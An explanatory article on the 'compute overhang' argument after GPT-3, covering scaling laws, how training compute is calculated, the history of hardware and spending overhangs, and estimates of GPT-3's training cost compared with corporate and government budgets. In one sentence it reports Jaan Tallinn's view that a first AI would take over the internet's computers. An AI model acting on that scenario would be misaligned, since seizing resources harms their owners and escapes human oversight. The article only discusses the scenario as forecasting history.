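# The compute overhang argument after GPT-3: how much room there was to scale AI, and what followed from it

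## GPT-3, training compute and the 2020 scaling laws

The compute overhang argument is a claim about how quickly AI systems could have grown after 2020. In May of that year, the AI company OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model whose abilities surprised many researchers. Its training run had cost a few million dollars. Li put the figure at $4.6 million in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, an overview for the cloud company Lambda. Large firms and governments could spend hundreds of times as much, so several writers on AI risk concluded that far larger models could follow almost immediately. They called the gap between what developers spent and what they could have spent an "overhang".

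That conclusion requires both a rich buyer and a reason to expect larger models to be better. In 2020 the reason came mainly from scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, training data and training compute.

### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

A language model like GPT-3 takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. GPT-3's tokens average about 0.7 words each. The model computes the probabilities through a long chain of multiplications and additions, and the adjustable numbers in that chain are its parameters. Training sets the parameters by repeatedly comparing the model's predictions with real text and shifting the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions.

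Loss is the average error of those predictions. Researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average over a large sample of text. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 11% on the correct token, and a loss of 1.76 to about 17%. A lower loss is better, but it can't reach zero because nobody can predict text with certainty.

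Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For models like GPT-3 a simple rule gives it to a good approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the run. The 6 is a count of operations per parameter per token. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two. The program must then work backwards through the chain to find out how each parameter contributed to the error. This backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one, because it needs two sets of derivatives, one for the parameters and one for the intermediate results. That adds four. The rule leaves out the attention operation, by which the model relates tokens to one another, but this typically accounts for less than a tenth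 of the total.

Training GPT-3 took 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens × 6, or about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Researchers often state such figures in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or about 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, so GPT-3 took roughly 3,640 of them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper in which OpenAI presented GPT-3, gives the method and the figures below, except for those in the last column, which are calculated by division.

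| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Petaflop/s-days | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large (2019) | 0.355 billion | 2,000 billion | 49 | 5,600 |
| GPT-3, 2.7B version | 2.65 billion | 300 billion | 55 | 113 |
| GPT-3, 13B version | 12.85 billion | 300 billion | 268 | 23 |
| GPT-3, full size | 174.6 billion | 300 billion | 3,640 | 1.7 |

The models in the first two rows took about the same amount of compute to train, although one is more than seven times the size of the other. With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a small model on a lot of data or a large model on much less.

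### GPT-3

OpenAI built GPT-3 by scaling up GPT-2, with few other changes to the design. GPT-3 had about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion. The training text grew from 40 gigabytes to 570, and the training compute from tens of petaflop/s-days to several thousand. Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of GPT-3, the smallest with 125 million parameters, on the same 300 billion tokens to measure the effect of size alone.

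Among GPT-3's results, in-context learning drew the most attention. At the time, developers usually fine-tuned a general language model for a task by training it further on thousands or hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. With GPT-3, a user could instead put examples in the prompt, typically ten to a hundred, and the model would continue the pattern without any change to its parameters. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, GPT-2 had scored 4%. GPT-3 scored 14.6% with only an instruction and 29.9% with examples in the prompt. A fine-tuned system that could look up documents scored 44.5%, but GPT-3 beat the same system on another quiz set, TriviaQA, by 71.2% to 68%. About 80 people tried to tell GPT-3's 200-word news articles from human ones and were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

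GPT-3 also had clear weaknesses, such as doing little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implied another. Brown and colleagues expected that scaling up pure text prediction would eventually run into limits.

Opinion was divided. Participants in a workshop summarised in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data, and several expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, an early enthusiast, remembered a colder reception. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written two years later, the GPT-3 paper met "no fanfare and much scoffing" at the waste of training a model a hundred times larger for moderate gains on benchmarks. The critics were right that some benchmark scores barely improved, but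 they discounted how regularly performance rose across the eight model sizes.

### What the scaling laws fitted

OpenAI had grounds to expect that regularity. In January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had reported on a large set of much smaller training runs. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. (They left out of the parameter count the tables that turn tokens into numbers, which made the trends cleaner.) Loss turned out to follow a power law in each of three quantities:

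- parameters: loss ∝ N^−0.076
- data: loss ∝ D^−0.095
- compute, if well allocated: loss ∝ C^−0.050

Under a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor divides the loss by the same amount, whatever the starting point. Each of these laws holds only while the other inputs are not in short supply; a huge model trained on too little text stops improving. Other design choices mattered surprisingly little. When Kaplan and colleagues varied a network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 while keeping the parameter count fixed, the loss changed by only a few per cent.

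The exponents are small. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which is a fall of about 11%, and a hundred times the compute lowers it by about 21%. The fitted formula gives a loss of about 1.76 for GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days and about 2.2 for a hundredth of that budget, which is in GPT-2's range. That hundredfold increase raises the typical probability the model assigns to the correct token from about 11% to about 17%. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

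Kaplan and colleagues also used the scaling laws to work out how to spend a compute budget. Larger models reach a given loss after training on less text, so they recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size, with N growing roughly as C^0.73. With ten times the compute, the model would be about five times larger and train on about twice as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. They also recommended stopping training early, when the loss is still about 10% above where it would eventually settle. They estimated that this would reach the same loss as the common practice of training almost to the end, using a model 2.7 times as large and 65% less compute.

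That advice favoured very large models, and in 2020 it was the best available guide. GPT-3 fits it, with fewer than two training tokens per parameter. Kaplan and colleagues had themselves noticed that their laws for data and compute contradict each other at large enough budgets, and a 2022 result moved the best split between model size and data a long way towards data.

### Why a smooth curve mattered

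Scaling laws encouraged investment in large models because they made improvement predictable, even though ten times the money bought only an 11% improvement. Research budgets normally pay for attempts, many of which fail. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) explains that scaling laws "de-risk investments" because a developer could work out in advance what resources a given loss would require, and weigh the cost against the usefulness of the result. The researchers wrote from Anthropic, an AI company, and several had worked on GPT-3, so they had made such investments and stood to make more. Their account is therefore good evidence of how developers reasoned, though weaker evidence that the reasoning was sound.

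GPT-3 was at least a serious test of the extrapolation. The trend that Kaplan and colleagues had fitted to small models continued for another two orders of magnitude of compute with only small deviations, although Brown and colleagues thought there might be a slight bend at the top. The continued trend impressed Gwern, whose 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* became one of the best-known arguments for scaling further. Gwern had expected the curve to flatten so much by about 100 billion parameters that larger models would be hard to justify, but it had not. In October 2020, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues) reported curves of the same general form for images, video and mathematical problems, but with a constant minimum below which the loss would not fall.

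Kaplan and colleagues stated that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their scaling laws, and that without one it was difficult to know when to trust the laws. The case for a run a hundred times larger than GPT-3 was that the trend had held so far. That is reasonable evidence, but it doesn't show where the trend will end.

Ord calls the laws proof of "poor but predictable scaling", and attributes the enthusiasm of people such as OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei to how much more could be spent. A large company could afford even a run thousands of times larger than any before it. On this reading, the scaling laws and the overhang argument depend on each other, because returns this slow are worth pursuing only if a developer can multiply its budget many times over and the returns continue as it does.

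### Predicting loss and predicting abilities

The scaling laws predicted loss, but customers pay for translation, working code or correct answers. The people who worried about GPT-3's successors were also concerned with what those systems would be able to do.

GPT-3's own results show that a model's loss can improve smoothly while a particular skill improves abruptly. Loss fell steadily from the smallest version to the largest, but Ganguli and colleagues report that on three-digit addition, versions below 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version 8%, and the full model 80%. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, since Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the addition problems and found only 17. Loss is an average over a wide range of text, so it can change steadily even when a single skill jumps. Ganguli and colleagues compare this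 to the difference between climate and weather. Kaplan and colleagues had given the same warning before GPT-3 existed, noting that an economy's steady growth does not reveal which technologies are behind it.

Part of the jump may come from the scoring, because a sum counts as right only if every digit is right. If a model got each of three digits right 43% of the time, independently, it would get 8% of whole answers right. At 93% per digit, it would get 80% right. A fairly steady gain in the underlying skill can therefore look sudden. Researchers have since tried to remove such effects by choosing better measures. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of this work, concludes that careful choice reduces the irregularity but doesn't eliminate it.

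Later evidence on whether abilities can be forecast is mixed. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that task performance followed a clean linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the set-up could alter the trend completely. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) disagree in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters, holding the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, and predicted accuracy on twelve benchmarks directly from training compute with an average error of about two percentage points.

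This is a real success, but of limited use for the overhang argument. The runs that Krajewski and colleagues predicted were at most 6.7 times larger than those they had fitted, whereas Gwern was talking about models 100 to 1,000 times larger than GPT-3. They also fitted their curves only to models that already scored at least five points above chance, so the method can extrapolate a skill that has begun to show but can't predict when a new one will appear. The closest thing to a long-range forecast is OpenAI's 2023 forecast of GPT-4's average score on programming problems, which was based on runs with as little as a thousandth of the compute. Even there, larger models did not always do better on individual problems.

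In 2020 no such forecasts of abilities existed. A firm thinking of spending a hundred times what GPT-3 cost could estimate fairly well how much better the new model would predict text, but it could only guess whether the model would do anything that people would pay for or should fear.

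## What "overhang" meant before and after GPT-3

Writers on AI were using the word "overhang" at least ten years before GPT-3. At first, they used it to ask what would happen if someone wrote the software for human-level AI when the world already had far more computing power than the software needed. After GPT-3, whose abilities came from an expensive training run, people began to ask how much more expensive the next run could be. The older meanings stayed in use, so two people who agree that there is an overhang may expect quite different things.

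### Computers that AI researchers did not have

The idea of an overhang predates the term. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) estimated how much computing power would match a human brain. He started from the retina, which detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 100 million MIPS.

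The best supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. Moravec thought this was close to the computing power of the brain, but he did not expect anybody to use such machines for AI. Their owners needed them for physical simulations, which had no cheaper substitute, whereas human minds were plentiful. "AI research must wait for the power to become more affordable," he wrote.

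Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whether Moravec would endorse a government firing most AI researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest, if computing power sets the pace of progress. Moravec replied that the AI field could not have afforded a serious supercomputer even by pooling several decades of spending. Moving the equipment of 99% of AI sites to the other 1% would give those researchers a hundred times more computing power each. He thought this was worth about seven years of progress, but that the political reaction would cost the field 90% of its funding. He also doubted that ten researchers with enormous machines could do enough trial and error.

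Gwern later applied the word "overhang" to the situation Moravec had described. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, no owner of a supercomputer would have let researchers tie it up for years while they worked out the small adjustments that neural networks need. Little had changed by 2020, when the only deep-learning research Gwern could find that used Summit, a US government supercomputer, was in materials science and biology, apart from one paper on classifying video.

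### The hardware overhang

The term "hardware overhang" was in use by October 2010, when Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarised a conference talk he had given with Carl Shulman. The full argument is in Shulman and Sandberg (2010), *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. They argued that how suddenly an "intelligence explosion" (AI systems improving AI faster and faster) would happen depended on whether hardware or software was ready last.

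If hardware is the bottleneck, researchers will build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford a computer large enough to run it. They will then have little computing power to spare, and can run more copies of the AI only as fast as hardware improves.

If the software takes longer to invent, hardware keeps improving in the meantime. By the time the software is invented, a large computer can run many copies of the AI, or one much faster or bigger version. Sandberg called this surplus a hardware overhang. For example, if computing power per dollar doubles every two years, then after a twenty-year wait for the software, the original price of running one copy would pay for about a thousand.

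The arrival would therefore be gradual if it came early and sudden if it came late. Sandberg considered a sudden arrival more dangerous because society would have little time to prepare. He thought there was some evidence that software was the bottleneck, because hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 without comparable growth in machine intelligence.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, made the same argument in a passage quoted in the 2011 blog post *future technology merger or trainwreck*. He added that the first AI would find an internet full of computers to take over.

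The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea a wider audience in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's notes on the relevant chapter, Bostrom modelled the growth of a system's intelligence as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Spare hardware lowers recalcitrance because a project can grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more.

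A member of the reading group objected that if hardware was cheap and helpful, developers would already have used a lot of it on the way to human-level AI. Another suggested that the ability to use extra hardware might appear all at once, but conceded that this jump would itself need explaining. The objection is sound if developers notice that more hardware would help, but after GPT-3, several writers argued that most had not noticed.

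*Hardware overhang* (2018), by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. Once there was one powerful system, there would then probably be many. If the software comes first, while the hardware is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a time. The definition concerns the cost of running AI and does not mention the cost of training it.

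### Better use of the same computer

In August 2020 the forum user hippke tried to measure an overhang in computer chess. The post, *Measuring hardware overhang*, defines the term slightly differently, as a situation in which enough computing power is available but the algorithms use it poorly. Chess suited the purpose because players have numerical Elo ratings and chess programs date back to the 1950s. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using 480 special-purpose chess chips and algorithms that now count as simple. hippke asked how small a computer could have reached that level with modern software.

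The modern software was Stockfish 8, a leading conventional chess program. hippke simulated 10,000 matches in which Stockfish played slower versions of itself and a series of older programs. The slower versions could examine fewer positions per game, and hippke converted those limits into the speeds of real machines. On 2019 hardware, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400. Its rating fell to Kasparov's level, 2,850, at 68 MIPS, slightly below the 70 MIPS of a 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop processor from 1994.

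With the right program, then, a desktop computer could have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue did. The gap between old and new programs was, at its widest, slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or two to three orders of magnitude of compute. A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), gives the same range.

Neural networks performed less well on old hardware. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, reached a rating of about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, but Stockfish needed only about half as much compute to reach the same rating. Some older machines could not run the larger networks. The Stockfish result is therefore a doubtful guide to systems like GPT-3, and hippke wanted similar tests on problems such as voice and image recognition.

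Nobody could have made this measurement in 1994, because Stockfish did not exist yet. This kind of overhang can be seen only after someone finds the better algorithm, which took about twenty years in chess.

A similar gap can go unnoticed in training. *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives the example of OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. OpenAI kept changing the system's design while training it, then trained a second version, Rerun, from scratch with the final design. Rerun needed only 20% of the training and won 98% of its games against the original. This is a training-method overhang, in which a developer could train a better model by using the same compute differently. OpenAI's researchers pointed out that they could not have started with Rerun, because its design depended on what they learned from the first attempt.

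### From spare computers to spare money

Shulman and Sandberg had treated software as something people must invent, at a pace that extra hardware does little to change. GPT-3 did not fit this view well, because its abilities came from the training run and nobody had programmed them in. If a developer can get better software by paying for a larger run, it matters less whether hardware or software is ready first, and more how much compute somebody will pay for.

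In the months after GPT-3, "overhang" came to mean a situation in which people had been able to build transformative AI for some time but had not done so because nobody had realised it was possible. (Transformative AI usually means AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.) Once somebody realised, they would build a system far more capable than anyone expected. People who used the word this way measured the overhang by comparing GPT-3's cost with the budgets of the largest technology firms.

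A large budget shows that a firm could pay for a much bigger model, but the definition also requires that the model would be transformative and that the firm has overlooked this possibility. A budget shows neither, since a firm with plenty of money may have considered a billion-dollar run and decided against it. Budgets are direct evidence for the narrower claim of a spending overhang, which is that developers have far more money than they are spending and so could quickly make the largest training run much larger.

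Gwern used the old term for the new idea. *The Scaling Hypothesis* states in a note that there is a "hardware overhang" and maintains that the world could have built GPT-3 decades earlier by pooling its computing resources and science budgets. Gwern concluded that progress was now limited more by people than by hardware.

Moravec's figures allow a rough check on "decades earlier". If one instruction counts as one operation, a 1998 supercomputer running at 3 million MIPS would have needed about 3,300 years to do the 3.15 × 10^23 operations used to train GPT-3. Finishing in a year would have required 3,300 such machines, or about $66 billion at $20 million each. A group of rich countries could in principle have paid that, but no AI laboratory could have.

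The size of a spending overhang therefore depends on who is spending. GPT-3 cost much of what a small industrial research budget could cover, but very little of what a large firm or a state could spend.

### The gap between training and running

Running a neural network takes far less computing power than training it. Moravec foresaw this in 1998. He imagined computers at a factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, that would learn from big training sets and pass on the results to any number of cheap machines.

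Generating text requires only the forward pass, which takes about a third of the compute training uses per token. The compute used to train GPT-3 could therefore generate about 900 billion tokens, three times as many as it was trained on.

Suppose the training run took 30 days and each copy of the finished model writes ten tokens a second. The computers that trained the model could then run about 35,000 copies at once. Chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training, but even at a tenth of the efficiency they could run about 3,500. *The Scaling Hypothesis* also mentions thousands of copies on the same hardware. The electricity for 100 pages of GPT-3's output cost a few cents. Developers can often widen this gap between the computing needed to train a model and to use it by training a much smaller model to imitate the large one, though the gap narrows if a system writes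 at length before each answer.

This weakens Shulman and Sandberg's argument that an early arrival of AI would be gradual. They expected a hardware-limited AI to arrive with little computing power to spare, because they assumed that running it would take nearly all the hardware its developers could afford. If training takes far more computing power than running the AI, the computer used for training can run thousands of copies as soon as training ends, however early the AI arrives. A hardware overhang can then exist inside a single company, without a long wait for the software.

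### One lab under four definitions

A lab that has $1 billion to spend and whose best model cost $5 million to train would have an overhang under some definitions but not others.

| Sense | Question | Answer for this lab |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware overhang | Once the software for powerful AI exists, could existing computers run many copies? | Unknown. It depends on what the software needs and on the world's stock of computers, and the lab's budget settles neither. |
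| Spending overhang | Could the lab soon train a much larger model? | Yes, with up to 200 times the compute at current prices, if it can get the chips, data and engineers quickly. |
| Training-method overhang | Could the lab get a better model for the same $5 million? | Possibly, but nobody can tell how much better until somebody finds the method. |
| Training versus running | Could the computers that trained the model run many copies of it? | Yes, probably thousands, even if the lab had no money left. |

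The fuller definition from 2020 would also require the larger model to be transformative, which nobody could have worked out from the scaling laws.

Suppose the lab now spends the whole $1 billion on one run of the same length. It has used up its spending overhang, but the gap between the computing power needed to train the model and the power needed to run a copy has grown. If the lab follows the 2020 advice on model size, the new model is about 48 times larger, so each copy needs about 48 times the computing power. The lab has 200 times as much computing power as before, so it can run about four times as many copies. Whether scaling early shrinks "the overhang" therefore depends on which overhang is meant.

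### Attempts to settle the meaning

*Taboo "compute overhang"* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) advised people to avoid the term or define it every time, because Stein-Perlman had recently seen researchers use several different definitions. When he asked some friends what "hardware overhang" meant, they also gave different answers, most commonly that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. This informal poll shows that people disagreed, but it is weak evidence of how common each meaning was.

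Stein-Perlman considered his friends' most common answer useless. He argued that with arbitrarily good methods, a developer could train human-level AI on very little hardware, so a claim that the world has enough hardware means nothing until somebody specifies how good the methods are. He thought the relevant facts for forecasts and decisions are how much hardware developers are using and how much a lab could use if it wanted to, rather than the global supply.

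The objection succeeds against the bare claim that enough hardware exists. It has less force against the AI Impacts definition, which concerns how many copies of a particular piece of software the available hardware could run once somebody has developed it. There is a definite number, although nobody can know it in advance.

For people who wanted a single official definition, Stein-Perlman suggested that a compute overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. This is close to a spending overhang, but it is a matter of degree and counts every obstacle to a larger run, so a firm with a billion dollars and no chips to buy would have little overhang. The definition also doesn't require that nobody has realised what is possible, so a firm's reasons for not spending more don't matter.

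One commenter defended something like the rejected meaning by recasting it as the probability that developers are only one or a few easily found insights away from building artificial general intelligence (AGI) with much less compute than the largest runs to date. The commenter accepted that this was fuzzy, since even someone who knew every possible design could not tell how soon researchers would find the right one. But the possibility matters for strategy, and Stein-Perlman's definition leaves it out. Under his definition, a lab that had already scaled its runs as far as it could would have no overhang, even though it might be one discovery away from a far more capable system.

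One commenter in the discussion also distinguished overhangs before AGI from overhangs after it. Before AGI, there is an overhang if somebody invents an algorithm sufficient for AGI before developers have scaled training runs to the largest attainable size. After AGI, the overhang is how much more intelligence a better design would get out of the same training compute. The commenter first described this second overhang as a gap in compute, but corrected the description when asked what the gap was between. Another participant listed seven uses of the term, including the chance that a small group far from the largest computers makes a breakthrough and the chance that controls on compute would alter the course of AI research.

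Stein-Perlman's definition is the easiest of these to apply to 2020. It requires the size of the largest training run and an estimate of how much larger a run somebody could have completed within, say, a year. The first figure is GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The second depends on how much money was available and how quickly somebody could use it to buy chips, engineering work and data.

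## The case that GPT-3 was cheap

OpenAI did not publish what GPT-3 cost to train, so outsiders estimated it from the number of operations in training and the cost of renting chips. Those who saw a spending overhang then compared the estimate with the budgets of technology firms, scientific megaprojects and the US space programme. Their case is strong for a model trained with a hundred times GPT-3's compute, but weaker at a thousand times, where it depends on the assumed price per operation.

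### Renting chips for one training run

The best-known estimate is Li's, and it has four steps:

1. Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP.
2. A V100, the NVIDIA chip that OpenAI used, performs 28 trillion operations per second (28 TFLOP/s).
3. A single V100 would therefore need about 1.12 × 10^10 seconds, or 355 years.
4. That is 3.1 million hours. At $1.50 an hour, the bill comes to about $4.6 million.

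The $1.50 was Lambda's own rate, which Li described as the lowest on the market for customers who reserve chips for three years. Li assumed a speed of 28 TFLOP/s, double the V100's theoretical speed for 32-bit numbers, because 16-bit numbers need half as much work. The V100 also contains tensor cores, circuits built for the multiplications in neural networks, which can in theory reach 112 TFLOP/s, but Li expected real programs to gain much less from them. In TechTalks' *The GPT-3 economy* (2020), Li added that the true cost would be above $4.6 million, because chips in a cluster lose time passing data to one another.

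A year later, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) gave better figures. It used OpenAI's own measurement of the chips' average speed during the run, 24.6 TFLOP/s, which is about 20% of the 125 TFLOP/s it gives as the V100's peak. It lists 10,000 V100s running for 14.8 days, or 3.55 million chip-hours. At Li's price, these would cost $5.3 million, about 15% more than Li's figure. This cost depends on the total chip-hours, so 5,000 chips running for twice as long would cost the same.

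OpenAI could only have paid less with cheaper chips or higher utilisation. *Carbontracker* (2020), a paper on the energy used in training, calculated that about 310 V100s working at peak speed could have trained GPT-3 in 90 days. That is 670,000 chip-hours, or $1 million at Li's price, which is a minimum because nobody reaches peak speed in practice.

A week after the GPT-3 paper came out, the news site VentureBeat gave a higher estimate of the training cost, $12 million, without citing a source. The chip-maker NVIDIA repeated the number in *Pushing Forward the Frontiers of Natural Language Processing*. VentureBeat's estimate and Li's may differ only in the rental price. According to TechTalks, an Amazon machine with eight V100s cost between $10 and $30 an hour, depending on the customer's plan, or $1.25 to $3.75 per chip. At those rates, 3.55 million chip-hours would have cost about $4.4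 million with a long contract, which is close to Li's figure, and about $13.3 million without one, which is close to VentureBeat's.

### Buying the chips

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a cluster that Microsoft provided, and that hardware had to be bought before training could start. TechTalks gives a price of about $9,000 for a V100, so 10,000 of them would have cost $90 million without servers. NVIDIA's DGX-1, a server that included eight V100s, cost about $130,000, so 1,250 of them would have cost $163 million. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) adds about 23% for the network that connects the servers, which would bring the total to $200 million. These are retail prices, and Microsoft probably paid less.

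The purchase price is therefore around forty times the rental price of the run. This is normal, because the owner can use the cluster for years and a run occupies it for a few weeks. Cottier and colleagues found that buying the hardware typically costs 10 to 100 times the share of its value that one run uses up. For GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, they estimated that the hardware cost $800 million to buy and the run cost $40 million, including energy.

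Their method measures the cost of a training run by how much value the chips lose during it, as better chips come onto the market. A chip keeps about 72% of its value after a year. For a $200 million cluster, the method puts GPT-3's cost at about $2.6 million if the cluster was new and $1.4 million if it was two years old. Electricity would add about $130,000 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, based on Patterson and colleagues' estimate that GPT-3 used 1,287 megawatt-hours.

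*Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), by the research group Epoch AI, uses a simpler rule and assumes that developers replace their chips every two years. GPT-3's training run would then have used up 2% of the chips' working life, or $1.8 million of the $90 million. Epoch AI warned that its estimates could be several times too high or too low. It treated cloud prices as an upper bound on the cost of a run because they include the provider's profit.

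The right cost figure for the overhang argument depends on the firm. A company with a large cloud business can rent out the chips after the training run, so its cost is close to the share of their value that the run uses up. A company with no other use for the chips has to rent them at market prices or buy them and risk losing the whole purchase price.

### Experiments and staff

The final training run is only part of a project's cost, because developers first train smaller models to choose the design and settings, and some runs fail. *The Cost of Training NLP Models* (2020), an overview from the AI company AI21 Labs, estimates that one run of Google's largest T5 model, with 11 billion parameters, cost well above $1.3 million at list prices. With two or three runs of the large model and hundreds of small ones, the whole project may have cost $10 million.

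GPT-3 probably cost less than that. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, OpenAI needed only one full-size run because it had already done so much research on how small models scale. Even the second-largest version of GPT-3, with 13 billion parameters, took only about 7% of the compute of the full model.

Estimates of the extra compute vary widely. An expert quoted by TechTalks put research and development at 1.5 to 5 times the cost of the final run, for a total of $11.5 million to $27.6 million including the run. Cottier and colleagues estimated, partly from evidence about GPT-3, that a project's total compute, including the final run, is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run alone. Patterson and colleagues mention an automated search for better designs in which the exploration cost about as much as the final training run.

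Proponents of the overhang argument guessed in 2020 that GPT-3 had cost about $10 million in labour on top of $5 million in compute. Cottier and colleagues found that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total cost of four large models, including GPT-3, if company shares count as pay, and 19% to 33% if they do not. They considered their pay estimates particularly unreliable for OpenAI's early years, when its shares were hard to value.

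If the final run cost $5.3 million, these ratios imply a total of $9 million to $42 million. The upper end is probably too high, because the staff shares come from a method that prices compute below rental rates. The 2020 guess of $15 million is within the range.

| What the figure covers | Cost | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Final run, chips at peak speed | $1 million | *Carbontracker*'s chip time at $1.50 an hour |
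| Final run, value lost by the cluster | $1.4–2.6 million | Cottier and colleagues' method at retail prices |
| Final run, rented, assumed speed | $4.6 million | Li |
| Final run, rented, measured speed | $5.3 million | Patterson and colleagues' chip time at $1.50 an hour |
| Final run, press figure | $12 million | VentureBeat, no source given |
| Final run and experiments | $11.5–27.6 million | TechTalks |
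| Final run, experiments and staff | $9–42 million | Cottier and colleagues' ratios applied to $5.3 million |
| Purchase of the cluster | About $200 million | Retail prices |

Estimates of GPT-3's cost differ mostly because they count different things. The price of renting the compute for the final training run is the best single figure for estimating what a larger model would cost, because other expenses, such as researchers' salaries, need not grow in proportion to compute.

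### What firms and governments could pay

In mid-2020, proponents compared the $5 million cost of training GPT-3 with the budgets of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Each company spent about $20 billion a year on research and development, and roughly the same amount on capital expenditure (long-lived assets such as data centres and chips). Proponents rounded the combined total to $100 billion a year. GPT-3's training run would have been 0.005% of that.

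A hundredfold scale-up would cost about $500 million at the same price per operation. Proponents allowed for $1 billion or more, about 1% of the combined budgets, and expected projects of this size to follow. Each company would have to fund its project alone, so its own $40 billion budget is the more relevant comparison. Spending $1 billion, or 2.5% of that budget, would be a major decision for a firm but well within its means.

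Technology investors had also risked such sums on AI. Waymo, the self-driving car company, was raising rounds of $2 billion, although its product was further from the market than a language model.

Proponents used the Apollo programme as an upper limit on what a government might spend. They estimated that the same share of today's US economy would be about $1 trillion. That limit is generous, because the United States spread Apollo's cost over more than a decade. Epoch AI's threshold for a very large investment in AI is lower, at $233 billion for a single training run, or about 1% of US output in 2021.

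*The Scaling Hypothesis* makes the same point with a longer list of projects:

- The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion at the time, or $28 billion after inflation. Gwern joked that researchers were wondering whether their field could afford more than a ten-thousandth of a Manhattan Project. GPT-3 comes to about two ten-thousandths, and a hundredfold scale-up to about 2%.
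- ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, has cost more than 5,000 times as much as GPT-3.
- The Large Hadron Collider cost more than $9 billion, and in 2020 physicists were asking for $24 billion for a successor. The United States spent $2 billion on another collider, the Superconducting Super Collider, and never finished it.
- The final version of IBM's Deep Blue reportedly cost more than $5 million in 1997. After inflation, this is nearly twice the cost of GPT-3's training run.

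Deep Blue is the most relevant of these comparisons because it was also an AI project and a private company paid for it. IBM spent more on a machine that could only play chess than GPT-3 cost.

Gwern thought that models with trillions of parameters were possible with a few thousand chips and a budget of $10 million to $100 million. That budget is about right for 1 trillion parameters. Under the 2020 advice on how to divide compute between model size and data, a model of that size needs about 11 times GPT-3's compute, or about $58 million at the rental price. A model with 2 trillion parameters would cost about $150 million, which is above his range.

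The same figures looked high to people with smaller budgets. *The Cost of Training NLP Models* noted that few companies, and certainly few startups, could afford $10 million for a project like T5. Bryan Catanzaro of NVIDIA thought language modelling was becoming "constrained by economics". None of this contradicts the overhang argument, which requires only a few very rich buyers.

### How far GPT-3 was from the earlier trend

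GPT-3's training compute was also small compared with what earlier growth would have predicted. *AI and Compute*, a 2018 OpenAI analysis, charted the compute used in the largest AI training runs and found that it was doubling every 3.4 months. The chart put AlphaGo Zero, the Go program DeepMind presented in October 2017, at about 1,860 petaflop/s-days. *The Scaling Hypothesis* adds GPT-3 to the chart and notes that it took only twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

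If the compute used in the largest training runs had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, it would have reached about 1 million petaflop/s-days by May 2020. GPT-3 used 3,640, about 1/275 of that.

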